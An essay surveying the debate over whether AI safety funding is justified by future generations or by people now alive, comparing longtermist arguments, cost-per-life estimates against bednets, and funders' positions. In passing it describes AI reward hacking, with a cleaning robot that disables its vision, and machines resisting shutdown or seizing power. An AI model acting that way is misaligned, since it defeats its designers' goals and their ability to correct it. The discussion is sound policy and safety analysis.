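Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) made the case to general readers. Ord had come to the subject reluctantly, after years of work on global poverty, and had founded Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities. He argues that humanity has had the power to destroy itself since the first atomic bomb, and that this power is growing faster than humanity's wisdom. He puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six.

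AI accounts for more of that risk than anything else. Ord puts it at one in ten, compared with one in thirty for engineered pandemics and about one in a thousand each for nuclear war and climate change. In *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he broke the figure down into about a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future. His reason for the second number is that humans control the rest of the world because of their mental abilities, so it is unclear why they would stay in charge of machines with greater ones.

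Future generations play no part in that estimate. They come in when Ord explains why a catastrophe would matter, and even there they are only part of the explanation. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Precipice*, a review of the book, the reviewer identifies five moral arguments:

- An existential catastrophe could make people now alive suffer and die.
- It could prevent trillions of future people from living good lives, and prevent future beauty and achievement.
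- Past generations made great sacrifices to build up what we have, and we may owe it to them to pass it on.
- Humanity as a whole should be prudent about its own future, as a sensible individual is.
- We may be the only rational beings in the universe.

Ord wanted this breadth because he thought effective altruists too often argued from tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, which many people found unconvincing. His conclusion is also fairly modest. He calls safeguarding humanity "a central priority of our time" and says people need not drop everything else they hold dear.

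The reviewer doubted that moral theories agree as widely as this list suggests. People who think that new miserable lives make the future worse, but that new happy lives don't make it better, might prefer a painless extinction to a long future. But they would dread a permanent dystopia, and the reviewer thought that dystopia makes up a larger share of the risk from AI than of the risk from other existential dangers. If so, reducing AI risk has support from people who would care little about deflecting an asteroid for the sake of later generations.

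### Greaves and MacAskill's argument

Ord's book is a case for giving existential risk more attention. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill try to establish something much stronger, that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what we do today. They first published the paper in 2019 and revised it substantially in 2021. For a society deciding how to spend money, their argument runs as follows:

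1. The future will contain, in expectation, a vast number of beings, and their well-being counts for as much as ours.
2. The best proven way to help people in the near future, giving out bednets against malaria, saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.
3. The world may soon settle into one of several states that would last for an extremely long time, and some of these are far better than others. Extinction is one such state, and control by a superintelligent AI would be another.
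4. Money spent now can change the odds between these states. The expected benefit to the far future is many times what bednets achieve, and the spending does no net harm in the near future.
5. Therefore the best options overall are among the best for the far future, and most of their value lies there.

Greaves and MacAskill say the same reasoning applies to a philanthropist with $10,000 and to a graduate choosing between development economics and AI safety.

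Their fourth premise needs numbers, and they admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence about AI safety work. They cite surveys of experts, including one of 352 AI researchers, and report that experts tend to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1% to 10%. To be conservative, they assume 0.1% over the coming century. They then estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would eliminate at least 1% of that risk. This would lower the risk by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000, which works out to one in a trillion for each $100 spent.

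The value of that cut depends on how many future beings there are. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is 10^24, which allows for space settlement and conscious computers. They also use a low estimate of 10^18 and a restricted one of 10^14, or 10 billion people per century on Earth for a million years. The table gives the expected number of lives that $100 would save, or the equivalent in value.

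| | 10^24 future beings | 10^18 | 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing extreme pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

AI is the only one of the three dangers for which further spending beats bednets in every column. The argument for AI safety can also still appeal to people with person-affecting views, who can reject the rows on asteroids and pandemics. An AI that seized power might settle the stars, and a dictator with an obedient AI might want a great many subjects. Either way, the population would be large, and AI safety work would change how well its members lived. Greaves and MacAskill concede that this doesn't persuade people who refuse to compare any two futures containing different people. The argument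 also wouldn't work for anyone who discounts future well-being, even modestly, just because it comes later.

Their figures can also be used to check how much of the case rests on people who are not yet born. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, spending $100 to cut the risk by one in a trillion saves 0.008 of them on average. That is $12,500 per life, about three times the cost of saving one with bednets. On these assumptions, AI safety is a better use of money than bednets only if future people are counted. But the 0.1% risk is deliberately low. If the risk is Ord's 10% and $1 billion still removes a hundredth of it, the cost falls to $125 per life, and AI safety is the better use of money even for someone who counts only the living. The two cost the same per life at a risk of about 0.3%. All these estimates depend on the guess that $1 billion removes a hundredth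 of the risk, which is much harder to check than the price of a bednet.

Greaves and MacAskill regard the charge of fanaticism as an especially pressing objection. In an example from the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper, spending $1 billion for a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe may seem fanatical when the same money would almost certainly help many people now. They reply, among other things, that rejecting such gambles on principle also has implausible consequences. They accept that the argument fails on some numbers. With 10^14 future beings, a 0.001% risk of catastrophe, and 0.001% of that risk removed per $1 billion, $100 saves 0.001 lives, fewer than it would if spent on bednets. They consider that combination of numbers unreasonable.

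### How funders and advisers adopted the label

When Greaves and MacAskill revised their paper, the only major foundation they could name that made AI risk a key focus was Open Philanthropy, which was spending under $30 million a year on the problem. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Holden Karnofsky, who had criticised the Singularity Institute in 2012, was by then running Open Philanthropy. In early 2018 he described dividing its money between "long-termist" and "near-termist" giving, with AI risk on the long-termist side. By 2021 the foundation had organised its grants under two headings, Longtermism and Global Health and Wellbeing.

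80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers, took a similar position. On the page for an earlier podcast interview with Ord (*#6*), it presented his view that people can probably do the most good by helping the long-term future go well. In 2020 Robert Wiblin, its director of research, said *The Precipice* was now the first book he would give to anyone who wanted to know what 80,000 Hours recommends.

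Smaller donors could give to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individual researchers and small projects, many of them in AI safety. The largest new source of money was the FTX Future Fund, which the owners of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX set up in February 2022. MacAskill was one of its advisers. The fund aimed to improve humanity's long-term prospects, listed AI first among its interests and planned to spend at least $100 million that year. FTX collapsed in November, and the fund's staff resigned.

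By the end of the decade, people looking for money or advice on AI safety would usually find it under a longtermist heading, but they were not necessarily all longtermists. In its 2019 survey of effective altruists, Rethink Charity asked respondents to choose one of five broad causes, and 41% chose "Long Term Future/Catastrophic and Existential Risk Reduction". Among those who had separately rated AI risk a top priority, 85% chose it. But AI didn't clearly fit any of the other four causes, so a respondent who feared that AI would kill her own family would have chosen the same option as one concerned about the distant future.

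The survey shows people moving towards this group of causes. Of the 1,944 respondents who answered the question, 42% had changed their main cause since joining the movement. Most who changed had started with global poverty, and a little over half of them now chose the long-term category. The survey covered effective altruists in general, so the AI researchers these funders supported may have had quite different motives.

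### The route through machine learning

Machine learning researchers meanwhile made a case for safety that did not depend on population ethics. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. Most discussion of accidents had concerned superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues thought "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively, and that invoking them could lead to imprecise speculation.

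They describe five problems using an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- **Reward hacking.** Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight.** It should treat a stray sweet wrapper differently from a stray phone, but it can't ask a human about every object.
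- **Safe exploration.** It tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** It learned to clean factory floors and uses the same harsh chemicals in an office.

The vase example works the same way as Bostrom's machine that turns the solar system into a calculating device. A designer who rewards a machine for only one thing implicitly gives everything else no value, so the machine will do a great deal of damage elsewhere for a tiny gain. A simple fix, such as penalising every change to the room, can backfire by giving the robot a reason to stop other people from changing it.

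Amodei and colleagues argue for safety research without any premise about future generations. They say machine learning may soon control industrial processes and health systems, where even small accidents could do harm and reduce public trust in the technology. Larger accidents are harder to gauge, but they think it prudent to develop methods that will still work on more powerful systems. They expect their research to help with both short-term and long-term risks. This supports doing safety research, which is all they set out to show. They don't argue that it is a better use of money than bednets.

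In practice, the two routes could lead a longtermist and an engineer worried about hospital software to fund the same experiment. Greaves and MacAskill cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* when they describe the AI safety research that their $1 billion might pay for.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, returned the focus to extreme scenarios in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He thinks the field made a basic mistake by building machines that pursue fixed objectives. People cannot write down everything they care about, so a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective will pursue it at their expense and, as Bostrom had also argued, resist being switched off. Russell proposes machines that aim to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those are, and learn about them from human behaviour. Such a machine has a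 reason to let a person switch it off, because the attempt is evidence that it was about to do something the person would hate.

Russell's argument does not depend on future generations either. He compares AI to an asteroid due to hit the Earth in fifty years. Nobody would think it too early to prepare for the asteroid, and many people alive today would still be alive when it struck. He does discuss population ethics, but as a problem for machines that must decide on behalf of many people. Greaves and MacAskill cite his book for the claim that an AI might take over, but they make the claim about the size of the future themselves.

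### If the danger never passes

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts something close to the total view for the sake of argument but disputes the size of the longtermist estimate. He argues that longtermists often treat a reduction in risk today as if it secured the whole future, although humanity would still have to survive every later century.

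If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity has an 80% chance of reaching the next century, 64% of reaching the one after that, then 51%, then 41%, and so on. The sum of these chances is the expected number of centuries humanity has left after this one. For a constant risk r per century, the sum is (1 − r)/r.

| Risk per century | Expected further centuries |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4 |
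| 1% | 99 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 |

If people eliminated every threat to humanity for the next hundred years, and the risk then returned to 20% per century, humanity's expected future would grow from four centuries to five. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad concludes, surprisingly, that pessimism about existential risk weakens the case that reducing it is astronomically important.

On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, survival leads to 100 trillion future lives. With a constant 20% risk per century, surviving this century leads to an average of five more centuries, or 50 billion lives at 10 billion per century. The return on $100 of AI safety spending then drops from 100 lives to 0.05, only twice as good as bednets. Thorstad did a similar calculation for a biosecurity programme, which one published method had estimated to cost between $31 and $1,600 per year of life saved. When he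 included a total risk of 20% per century, the range became $12,500 to $625,000.

Ord had already given the main reply in *The Precipice*. He argues that humanity can't survive many centuries at a one-in-six risk per century, so the dangerous period will probably end within a few centuries, either because people reduce the risk or because they destroy themselves. Thorstad calls this the "time of perils" hypothesis. If the risk stays at 20% for two centuries after this one and then falls to 0.01%, a humanity that survives this century has a 64% chance of surviving the next two, and can then expect about 10,000 more. The expected future is then about 6,400 centuries instead of five, and $100 spent on AI safety saves 64 lives.

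The risk has to fall very far for this to work. If it settled at 1% per century, the expected future would be only about 64 centuries. Thorstad doubts that there is good evidence for such a steep fall. Harris's *Summary*, a digest of the paper, reports one of Thorstad's reasons: distance is little protection against a misaligned AI, so settling other planets may not make humanity as safe as people often hope.

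Advocates of AI safety have a more specific reason for expecting the risk to fall. Bostrom suggested in 2002 that superintelligence could help people manage other dangers, so getting AI right might itself end the dangerous period. This is speculative, but even a person who gives the three-century story a 1% chance still gets about 0.7 lives per $100, nearly thirty times the figure for bednets. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead as saying that it would be overconfident to give a very high or a very low probability to humanity's surviving for a billion years.

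The same reply questions whether the constant risk is close to 20%. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1% a year, or about 10% a century, and Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that was at least ten times too high. At Ng's figure, humanity could expect about a hundred more centuries. But people who think AI alone has a one-in-ten chance of ending humanity's prospects this century cannot use Ng's figure for the present, and have to argue that the risk will fall.

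Thorstad's objection does not change how much the deaths of people now alive count. Those 8 billion people would make up less than one ten-thousandth of the lives lost to extinction if survival would lead to 100 trillion future lives, but about a seventh if it would lead to only 50 billion.

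## 2021 to 2025: the argument that present lives are reason enough

In autumn 2021 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote in the charity's newsletter that if $234 billion could cut existential risk by one percentage point, it would save people already alive more cheaply than the charities GiveWell recommends, even if future generations counted for nothing. He thought that much money could probably do it. Over the next year several writers went further and argued that advocates of AI safety should stop opening with future generations. Most of the people who objected also wanted more AI safety work, but they doubted that a dollar spent on AI safety saves more living people than a dollar spent on bednets.

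### The case without future generations

Neel Nanda gave the most compact version early in 2022, soon after joining the AI company Anthropic. He reduced the case to two claims, that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime and that pandemics have at least a 0.1% chance. He thought either was enough to justify most of what effective altruist organisations were asking people to do. Nanda was highly sceptical of total utilitarianism, had some sympathy with person-affecting views and did not really call himself a longtermist. As far as he could tell, these disagreements with other effective altruists made almost no difference to what he should do.

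Nanda supports the 1% figure by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence through a very inefficient search, on a tight energy budget, in a head that had to fit through a birth canal, so engineers can plausibly do better. Much as Ord does, he then reasons that people would be living alongside a more capable species, as gorillas already do, and that gorillas survive mainly because we want them to. His own estimate was 10% to 20%, but he used 1% because he thought it was already enough. He compared it with bridges and aircraft, which everyone expects to fail far less often than one time in a thousand.

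He also had a practical reason for leaving out moral philosophy. Each extra premise is another claim a listener might reject, and someone who accepts that people in the distant future matter equally still has to be convinced that AI is dangerous.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, made a similar case in April 2022 in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*. He cited a report in which Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and 50% by 2052. If those dates were right, AI might kill readers under about 50 and everyone they knew. Alexander thought it strange to introduce such a danger by asking people how much they valued their descendants in the year 30,000. He also thought that talking about near-term death would focus objections on whether the danger is real, which was the question that most needed settling.

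In July a pseudonymous writer tried to measure the danger to one person. AISafetyIsNotLongtermist (2022), in *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, took the case of a 23-year-old man in Britain and asked what might kill him in the next 30 years:

1. Cotra's report supplied the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, arrives in each year.
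2. A report by Joe Carlsmith supplied a 7.9% chance that AGI, once built, leads to an existential catastrophe.
3. Together these give the man a 3.7% chance of dying because of AI.
4. British actuarial tables give him a 5.3% chance of dying from anything else.

If he dies young, the chance that AI killed him is 41% (3.7% out of 9%). No other single cause accounts for more than about a quarter of the remaining 5.3%, so AI is the most likely cause.

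The 41% is less certain than it looks. Carlsmith's 7.9% is for humanity losing power permanently, which might leave many people alive. One commenter calculated that if the AI figure were wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the result could be anything from 6% to 87%. The author conceded that almost everyone who had made a serious estimate of these risks was already inclined to worry about them. The post also does not claim that AI safety is the best cause for someone who counts only people now alive. Its author thought it probably was for anyone who valued the long-term future at even two to ten times the present, multiples far smaller than Bostrom's numbers.

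In *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, Matthew Yglesias took the argument to a general audience. He imagined someone on a bednet programme discovering a new malaria parasite that was likely to wipe out humanity within the lifetimes of people now alive. The discoverer would need to convince others that the parasite was real, but not of the philosophy that had led the discoverer to work on bednets. He thought Cotra's forecasts put AI in the same position. The forecasts might be wrong, but if they were right, even people who cared only about their town, or about fish, would have reason enough to act.

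### What a one-in-a-million chance is worth

The parasite analogy shows why people would want to stop an extinction they believed was coming, but not how much they should spend on a small chance of stopping one. Alexander did address that question, because he wanted to know when a longtermist would choose differently from a thoughtful person concerned with the next hundred years.

Alexander had to invent an example in which longtermists and people who count only present lives would disagree. One option would lift a billion people out of poverty for certain, and the other would have a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, so someone who counts only present lives has no preference. A longtermist would much rather prevent the war. Alexander dismissed the example as unrealistic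 because nobody ever gets the chance to end a billion people's poverty with certainty.

He then did the calculation for a more ordinary choice, between reducing extinction risk and funding health charities. With about 7 billion people in the world, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction is worth 7,000 lives. The best health charities could save that many for about $30 million, or roughly $4,300 each. A longtermist and a person who counts only present lives would disagree about a project only if it cost more than $30 million for each one-in-a-million reduction in the risk. Alexander doubted that anyone was proposing such projects. He wrote that nobody can reliably calculate chances that small, and that $30 million could probably fund a much bigger reduction.

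The word "probably" was the argument's weak point. *No, longtermism is not redundant*, a comment from June 2022, had already objected that people who made this argument showed only that extinction was likely and terrible. It said they also needed to show that another dollar or hour spent on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) did more good than the same dollar or hour spent on global health or farm animals. The commenter had seen no convincing estimate of this.

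### MacAskill's reply

William MacAskill replied to Alexander in the comments on the post. He agreed that the present danger was serious, and thought a sane world would do far more about global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years. But he was nervous about recruiting people with an argument that wasn't the recruiters' own reason for doing the work. He argued that a movement should promote its goals, because the best means of reaching them can change.

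Two of MacAskill's examples came from other movements. Campaigns that urge people to eat less meat for their health may lead them to switch from beef to chicken, which is bad for animals because it takes many more chickens to supply the same amount of meat. Environmentalists campaigned against nuclear power in the 1970s, and many still oppose it, though MacAskill considers it one of the best sources of clean energy.

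MacAskill described several ways the same thing could happen with AI. People who came to AI safety because they were afraid of dying might lose interest if progress slowed and the danger receded, whereas a longtermist would look for the next best way to protect the future. They might ignore the risk that AI does what its owners want and the owners lock in bad values permanently, which he thought could lose a large share of the future's expected value. They would also have a reason to speed AI up if aligned AI could give people now alive, themselves included, something close to immortality and the risk of misalignment looked small by comparison.

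The last of these worries was realistic. In another pseudonymous post, alternatively titled *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, the author estimated a 35% chance of being killed by AGI and a 43% chance of surviving AGI and living to see ageing solved. Someone who believed both estimates and cared only about people now alive would want AI to be safe but would not want to wait very long for it. Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence discusses that trade-off.

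The worry about a slowdown has not come true so far, because AI has advanced faster than most people in the field expected. It is also more an objection to building a movement on the present-lives argument than to the argument itself. If the danger shrank to almost nothing, someone who counted only present lives would be right, by her own standards, to fund bednets instead.

MacAskill also doubted that existential risk was an easier message to promote than longtermism. In tests by the research group Rethink Priorities, educated members of the public had liked the two messages roughly equally. When the group asked which of about ten risks governments should prepare for, AI came last. One reply to MacAskill was that starting with longtermism only adds a step, because nobody will work on AI risk without accepting the arguments about AI risk, and people who accept those seldom need longtermism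 as well.

### Lifland's test

In August 2022 the forecaster Eli Lifland tried to supply the missing comparison. He was suspicious of how neatly the argument worked out, because it implied that people should work on AI whether they cared equally about future generations or not at all. He counted only present lives and estimated what it would cost to save one through each of several causes.

| Cause | What Lifland assumed | Cost per life |
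|---|---|---|
| AI | $100 million a year for 30 years removes 1% of a 10% risk | $375 |
| Animal welfare | Ten times as cost-effective as global health | $450 (human-life equivalent) |
| Engineered pandemics | A published estimate of about $104,000, divided by about 100 | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $25 billion removes 1% of a 40% risk of a war that kills 5 billion | $1,250 |
| Global health | GiveWell's estimate | $4,500 |

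The AI figure starts from the 10% risk given in Ord's *The Precipice*. Some years earlier, 80,000 Hours had estimated that another $100 million a year would reduce AI risk by 1%. It did not make clear how long the spending had to continue, so Lifland assumed 30 years, for a total of $3 billion. The "1%" was also ambiguous, and he took it to mean a hundredth of the existing risk. A hundredth of 10% is 0.1 percentage points, which is equivalent to saving 8 million of the 8 billion people alive. Dividing $3 billion by 8 million gives $375 per life.

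By this estimate, saving a life through AI safety is twelve times cheaper than through global health. Lifland still called existential risk and the other causes approximately equal, by which he meant within a factor of ten to a hundred. The numbers are too rough to support a finer distinction. If the 1% meant a full percentage point, AI safety would cost $37.50 per life. If the same reduction took $30 billion instead of $3 billion, it would cost $3,750, not much less than bednets. The AI figure rested on one old guess and two interpretations of it, whereas GiveWell had spent years on its figure.

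The other rows are no more reliable. Lifland said he was assuming that nuclear risk was as easy to reduce as pandemic risk. But his figure of $1,000 per life for pandemics implies that removing 1% of pandemic risk costs about $2.4 billion, while he used $25 billion for nuclear war. At $2.4 billion, preventing nuclear war would cost $120 per life and rank first in the table. The nuclear estimate matters a good deal to someone who counts only present lives, because for them a war that killed 5 billion people would be more than half as bad as extinction, even if civilisation could recover.

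The row for animals depends on how much a chicken's suffering counts compared with a human's. One commenter thought that campaigns against factory farming might do 10 to 1,000 times as much good as work on existential risk. But anyone who strictly refuses to count future beings should care very little about a ban on cages, because farmed chickens live between 40 days and two years, and a ban mostly helps birds that haven't hatched when the campaign begins.

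Lifland also argued against the selfish version of the argument, in which people work on AI to protect themselves and their families. One researcher has only a tiny effect on the risk, so a person who cared only about herself would do better to enjoy the time she had left. The post about dying young had made much the same point, comparing AI safety to working on climate change. Personal danger can make the work feel urgent, but someone who takes a safety job because of the lives it might save must also be counting the lives of strangers.

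Lifland collected some reactions from funders. Luke Muehlhauser, by then at Open Philanthropy, thought AI risk was substantially harder to reduce than the $375 figure implied, given the projects available to fund. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, said that being 4 to 20 times better without counting future people "doesn't seem like a slam dunk". Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin told OpenAI's Sam Altman that the far future still mattered for setting priorities, because counting it increases how much worse extinction is than a nuclear war that most people survive.

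### Diminishing returns

Todd agreed with Lifland that making existential risk the *top* priority probably requires giving future generations considerable weight, perhaps 10 to 100 times that of the present one. He reasoned that the first $1 billion spent on existential risk should do a great deal, but he expected tens or even hundreds of billions to follow over the next few decades. The best projects would therefore be funded already, and he guessed that the returns on an additional donation would be 10 to 100 times lower.

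He suggested that the first percentage-point reduction in existential risk might cost $10 billion, or $125 for each of the 80 million lives it would save. The next might cost $100 billion or more, which is at least $1,250 per life. If each tenfold increase in spending makes the next dollar a tenth as useful, as Todd's best guess implied, Lifland's $375 rises to $3,750 after one such increase and to $37,500 after two. AI safety would then lose its advantage over global health once total spending had grown about twelvefold. Lifland also wasn't sure the early money had been especially well spent. He thought the field might be too young to have easy wins, and that it was unclear whether past work, apart from recruiting people, had done more good than harm.

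Yglesias drew a different lesson from diminishing returns, arguing that talk of prioritising was "a little bit fake" because most people almost immediately run out of useful things to do about AI. As a columnist he could write that the problem deserved attention, and had done so several times, but writing it every week would bore his readers. He gave a tenth of his subscription revenue to GiveWell's fund and didn't find that this interfered with his writing about AI. He had never heard anyone say they had a plan likely to prevent extinction but were $75 million short, and he felt sure that such a plan would get funded. Lifland accepted this for a journalist in Yglesias's position, but didn't think it helped a student choosing a career, who can't devote it to both malaria and AI.

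Alexander replied that he couldn't tell which decision Lifland's numbers were meant to inform. Ordinary people, he argued, won't work out the cost per life if they are offered a choice between saving everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages. Effective altruists were then spending more on global health than on animals and AI combined, so they weren't strictly following a present-lives calculation either. And a perfect philosopher would have other questions to settle before reaching longtermism, such as whether an AI that killed everyone would also end the suffering of farm animals, and whether that should count in its favour. He said his own longtermism was little more than a feeling that human extinction would be extra bad, even compared with many billions of deaths.

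One reader replied that there was an obvious decision at stake, namely how Sam Bankman-Fried should spend FTX's billions. Lifland answered mainly that it felt dishonest to tell students that present lives justified a career in AI safety if that was unclear, particularly when the person making the pitch had another reason. He was more comfortable with a pitch that included Alexander's feeling that extinction was extra bad, which Alexander had left out of the original post.

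Nanda's argument had faced similar objections. He accepted that someone could agree with both his claims and still think factory farming or global poverty was the bigger problem. A commenter, Ben Millwood, added that a problem's importance is not enough reason to work on it without a good plan for reducing it, and that many people in the field thought careless work on AI or pandemics would make matters worse. Nanda conceded the point about plans.

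### People now alive and the date of the catastrophe

Lifland's method overstated the case for work on AI by multiplying a risk spread over a century by all 8 billion people alive in 2022. A commenter pointed out that those people will gradually die and be replaced by others, so a catastrophe in 2090 would kill few of them. Those still alive by then would be old, with less life to lose.

In *The person affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018), Gregory Lewis counted the years of life that people already alive would lose to extinction. The world then had 7.6 billion people with an average of 32.5 years left, or 247 billion years in all. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction, spread evenly over the century, and took his estimate of what it would cost to reduce that risk from a paper on pandemics. The result was between about $1,500 and $26,000 per year of life saved. The best global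 health charities can save a year of life for much less, but Lewis thought his figures compared well with what rich countries pay for extra healthcare.

Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone dies at 75 and ages are spread evenly from 0 to 75. If the catastrophe is equally likely in any year of the next hundred, it would kill on average 37.5% of the people alive today. The correction then raises Lifland's figure from $375 to $1,000 per life, which is still less than a quarter of the cost for global health.

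Counting years of life saved instead of lives narrows the gap further. In this population the average victim of a catastrophe today would lose 37.5 years, and later victims would lose fewer. Malaria charities mostly save young children, who would have about 70 years left. AI safety then costs $40 per year of life saved, and global health about $64. Lifland's twelvefold advantage for AI safety has now shrunk to less than twofold, with the same assumptions about how dangerous AI is and how easily money can reduce the danger.

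### The break-even point

GiveWell directed $427 million to charities in 2025 and expects to direct about $1 billion in 2026 (GiveWell 2026). At $4,500 per life, $1 billion saves about 222,000 people, or one in 36,000 of the 8 billion alive. To save as many people in expectation, $1 billion of AI safety spending would have to cut the chance of extinction by one in 36,000, or about 0.003 percentage points. This is close to Alexander's rate of $30 million for each one-in-a-million reduction.

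The break-even point changes only a little with the price of saving a life through health charities. *Want to help save the most lives possible* reports that GiveWell now puts this price at $3,500 to $5,500, which implies a break-even point between 0.0023 and 0.0036 percentage points. The same article reports that rich countries have cut their foreign aid. Those cuts may keep the price low for a while, because they leave more good health programmes short of money. In *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025), Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) estimated that the more than $1 billion it had previously committed to GiveWell's recommendations had saved over 100,000 lives. To match 100,000 lives, AI safety spending would need to have cut the risk of extinction by 0.00125 percentage points.

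Whether AI safety spending clears the hurdle is much harder to say. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* gathers proposed standards for funding work on existential risk. A project that met the median standard, a reduction in risk of about 0.02 percentage points per $1 billion, would save lives at around $580 each and clear the hurdle roughly eightfold. But these standards are only opinions about what a project ought to achieve. Lifland had used a similar one, $100 million to $1 billion for each 0.01 percentage points, and a commenter objected that it was no evidence that such projects existed. Linch, the forum user who had proposed that standard, thought Lifland's use of it was defensible but admitted that much of the standard came from "an afternoon of relatively clear thinking".

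The more likely the catastrophe, the easier it is for spending to break even, provided that money removes a similar share of the risk. If the risk of extinction is 0.1%, $1 billion has to remove 2.8% of that risk to break even. At 1% it has to remove 0.28%, and at 10% only 0.028%. Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence, and at that level of risk removing 0.003% would be enough. But people this pessimistic about extinction tend to be pessimistic about research too. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and it would be odd to combine their estimate of the danger with an optimist's estimate of what another safety laboratory could do about it.

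The argument is also stronger if the catastrophe would come sooner, because more of the people now alive would still be living then. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* reported in March 2025 that the organization's staff thought AGI was plausible by 2030, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years before. The table uses the simplified population to show how many percentage points $1 billion would have to take off the chance of a catastrophe at each of three dates to match bednets.

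| Catastrophe happens in | People now alive who would die in it | Cut needed, counting deaths | Cut needed, counting years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 7.5 billion | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| 25 years | 5.3 billion | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| 50 years | 2.7 billion | 0.008 | 0.047 |

If the danger is 5 years away rather than 50, AI safety is about three times better value measured by deaths prevented, and about eight times better measured by years of life saved. Short timelines therefore strengthen the present-lives argument, but this effect is smaller than the uncertainty about what the money achieves. They may also make the money less effective, if a research programme needs ten years to produce anything useful.

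The possibility of doing harm can matter as much as the date. Suppose a $1 billion programme would cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points if it worked, more than three times the break-even rate, but has a 45% chance of backfiring, for instance by helping companies build more capable systems sooner, and raising the risk by 0.005 points. On average it then cuts the risk by only 0.00325 points, barely enough to match bednets. A longtermist could accept that result, but someone who counts only the living needs to know how likely the programme is to backfire before deciding whether to fund it.

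At a risk of 10%, a modest success rate is enough for AI safety to compete with the best health charities, and a fairly good one puts it ahead of them. The evidence doesn't show which of these the field has achieved. AI safety has to meet a much lower standard to justify government spending, because governments routinely pay millions of dollars to prevent one death among their own citizens.

### The argument over 80,000 Hours

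The dispute came back in March 2025, when 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on helping people work on AGI. Bowerman (2025) wrote on the EA Forum, in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, that the charity would keep its older material online but do little or no new research into careers unrelated to AI. The charity had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it had since revised its view of when AGI would arrive and believed there was limited time to influence AGI before laws and norms were set.

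80,000 Hours said its values had not changed. It still aimed to do the most good for others "over the long term", so the shift doesn't show that the charity had given up longtermism for the present-lives argument.

Zach Groff, who worked on AI full-time and was mostly persuaded of strong longtermism, was disappointed by the 80,000 Hours announcement. In the thread under it, he wrote that for an altruist choosing between causes, existential risk "seems to require longtermism", perhaps including a willingness to bet on tiny probabilities. He wanted the movement's central organisations to give some weight to causes that don't need such assumptions. He also cited a survey in which about 30% of effective altruists said they wouldn't have joined if the movement hadn't focused on their top cause, and for most of them that cause wasn't existential risk.

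Chana Messinger, who had recently joined the staff, replied that she valued a broad movement but wanted organisations to act on what they believed. She granted that the decision could be a mistake, either because AI was less dangerous than her colleagues thought or because of the damage to the wider community. Neither her reply nor the announcement included a calculation in terms of present lives.

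Other readers responded to Groff's remark about longtermism. One cited Alexander's post as proof that Groff was wrong. Groff replied that Alexander had been writing about how to persuade people, and agreed that longtermism was the wrong way to open most conversations. He also accepted that, even without longtermism, money spent on existential risk could be worth more than typical public spending, which is close to the case that Shulman and Thornley make in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. But he thought that ranking existential risk above animal welfare and global health did require longtermism. Another commenter took nearly the same position as Lifland, that caring about existential risk doesn't require longtermism but putting it first probably does.

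Greg Colbourn thought this missed how close the danger was. He wrote that there was nothing longtermist or fanatical about trying to stop an uncontrollable AI from killing you and everyone else in the near future. Someone who agreed with him added that ordinary people don't need philosophy to understand that AGI could kill their children. A reader who mostly shared Colbourn's views still downvoted him because he had answered a question nobody was asking. Everyone in the thread agreed that preventing extinction was worth a lot, but they disagreed about whether the next dollar would do more good there than elsewhere.

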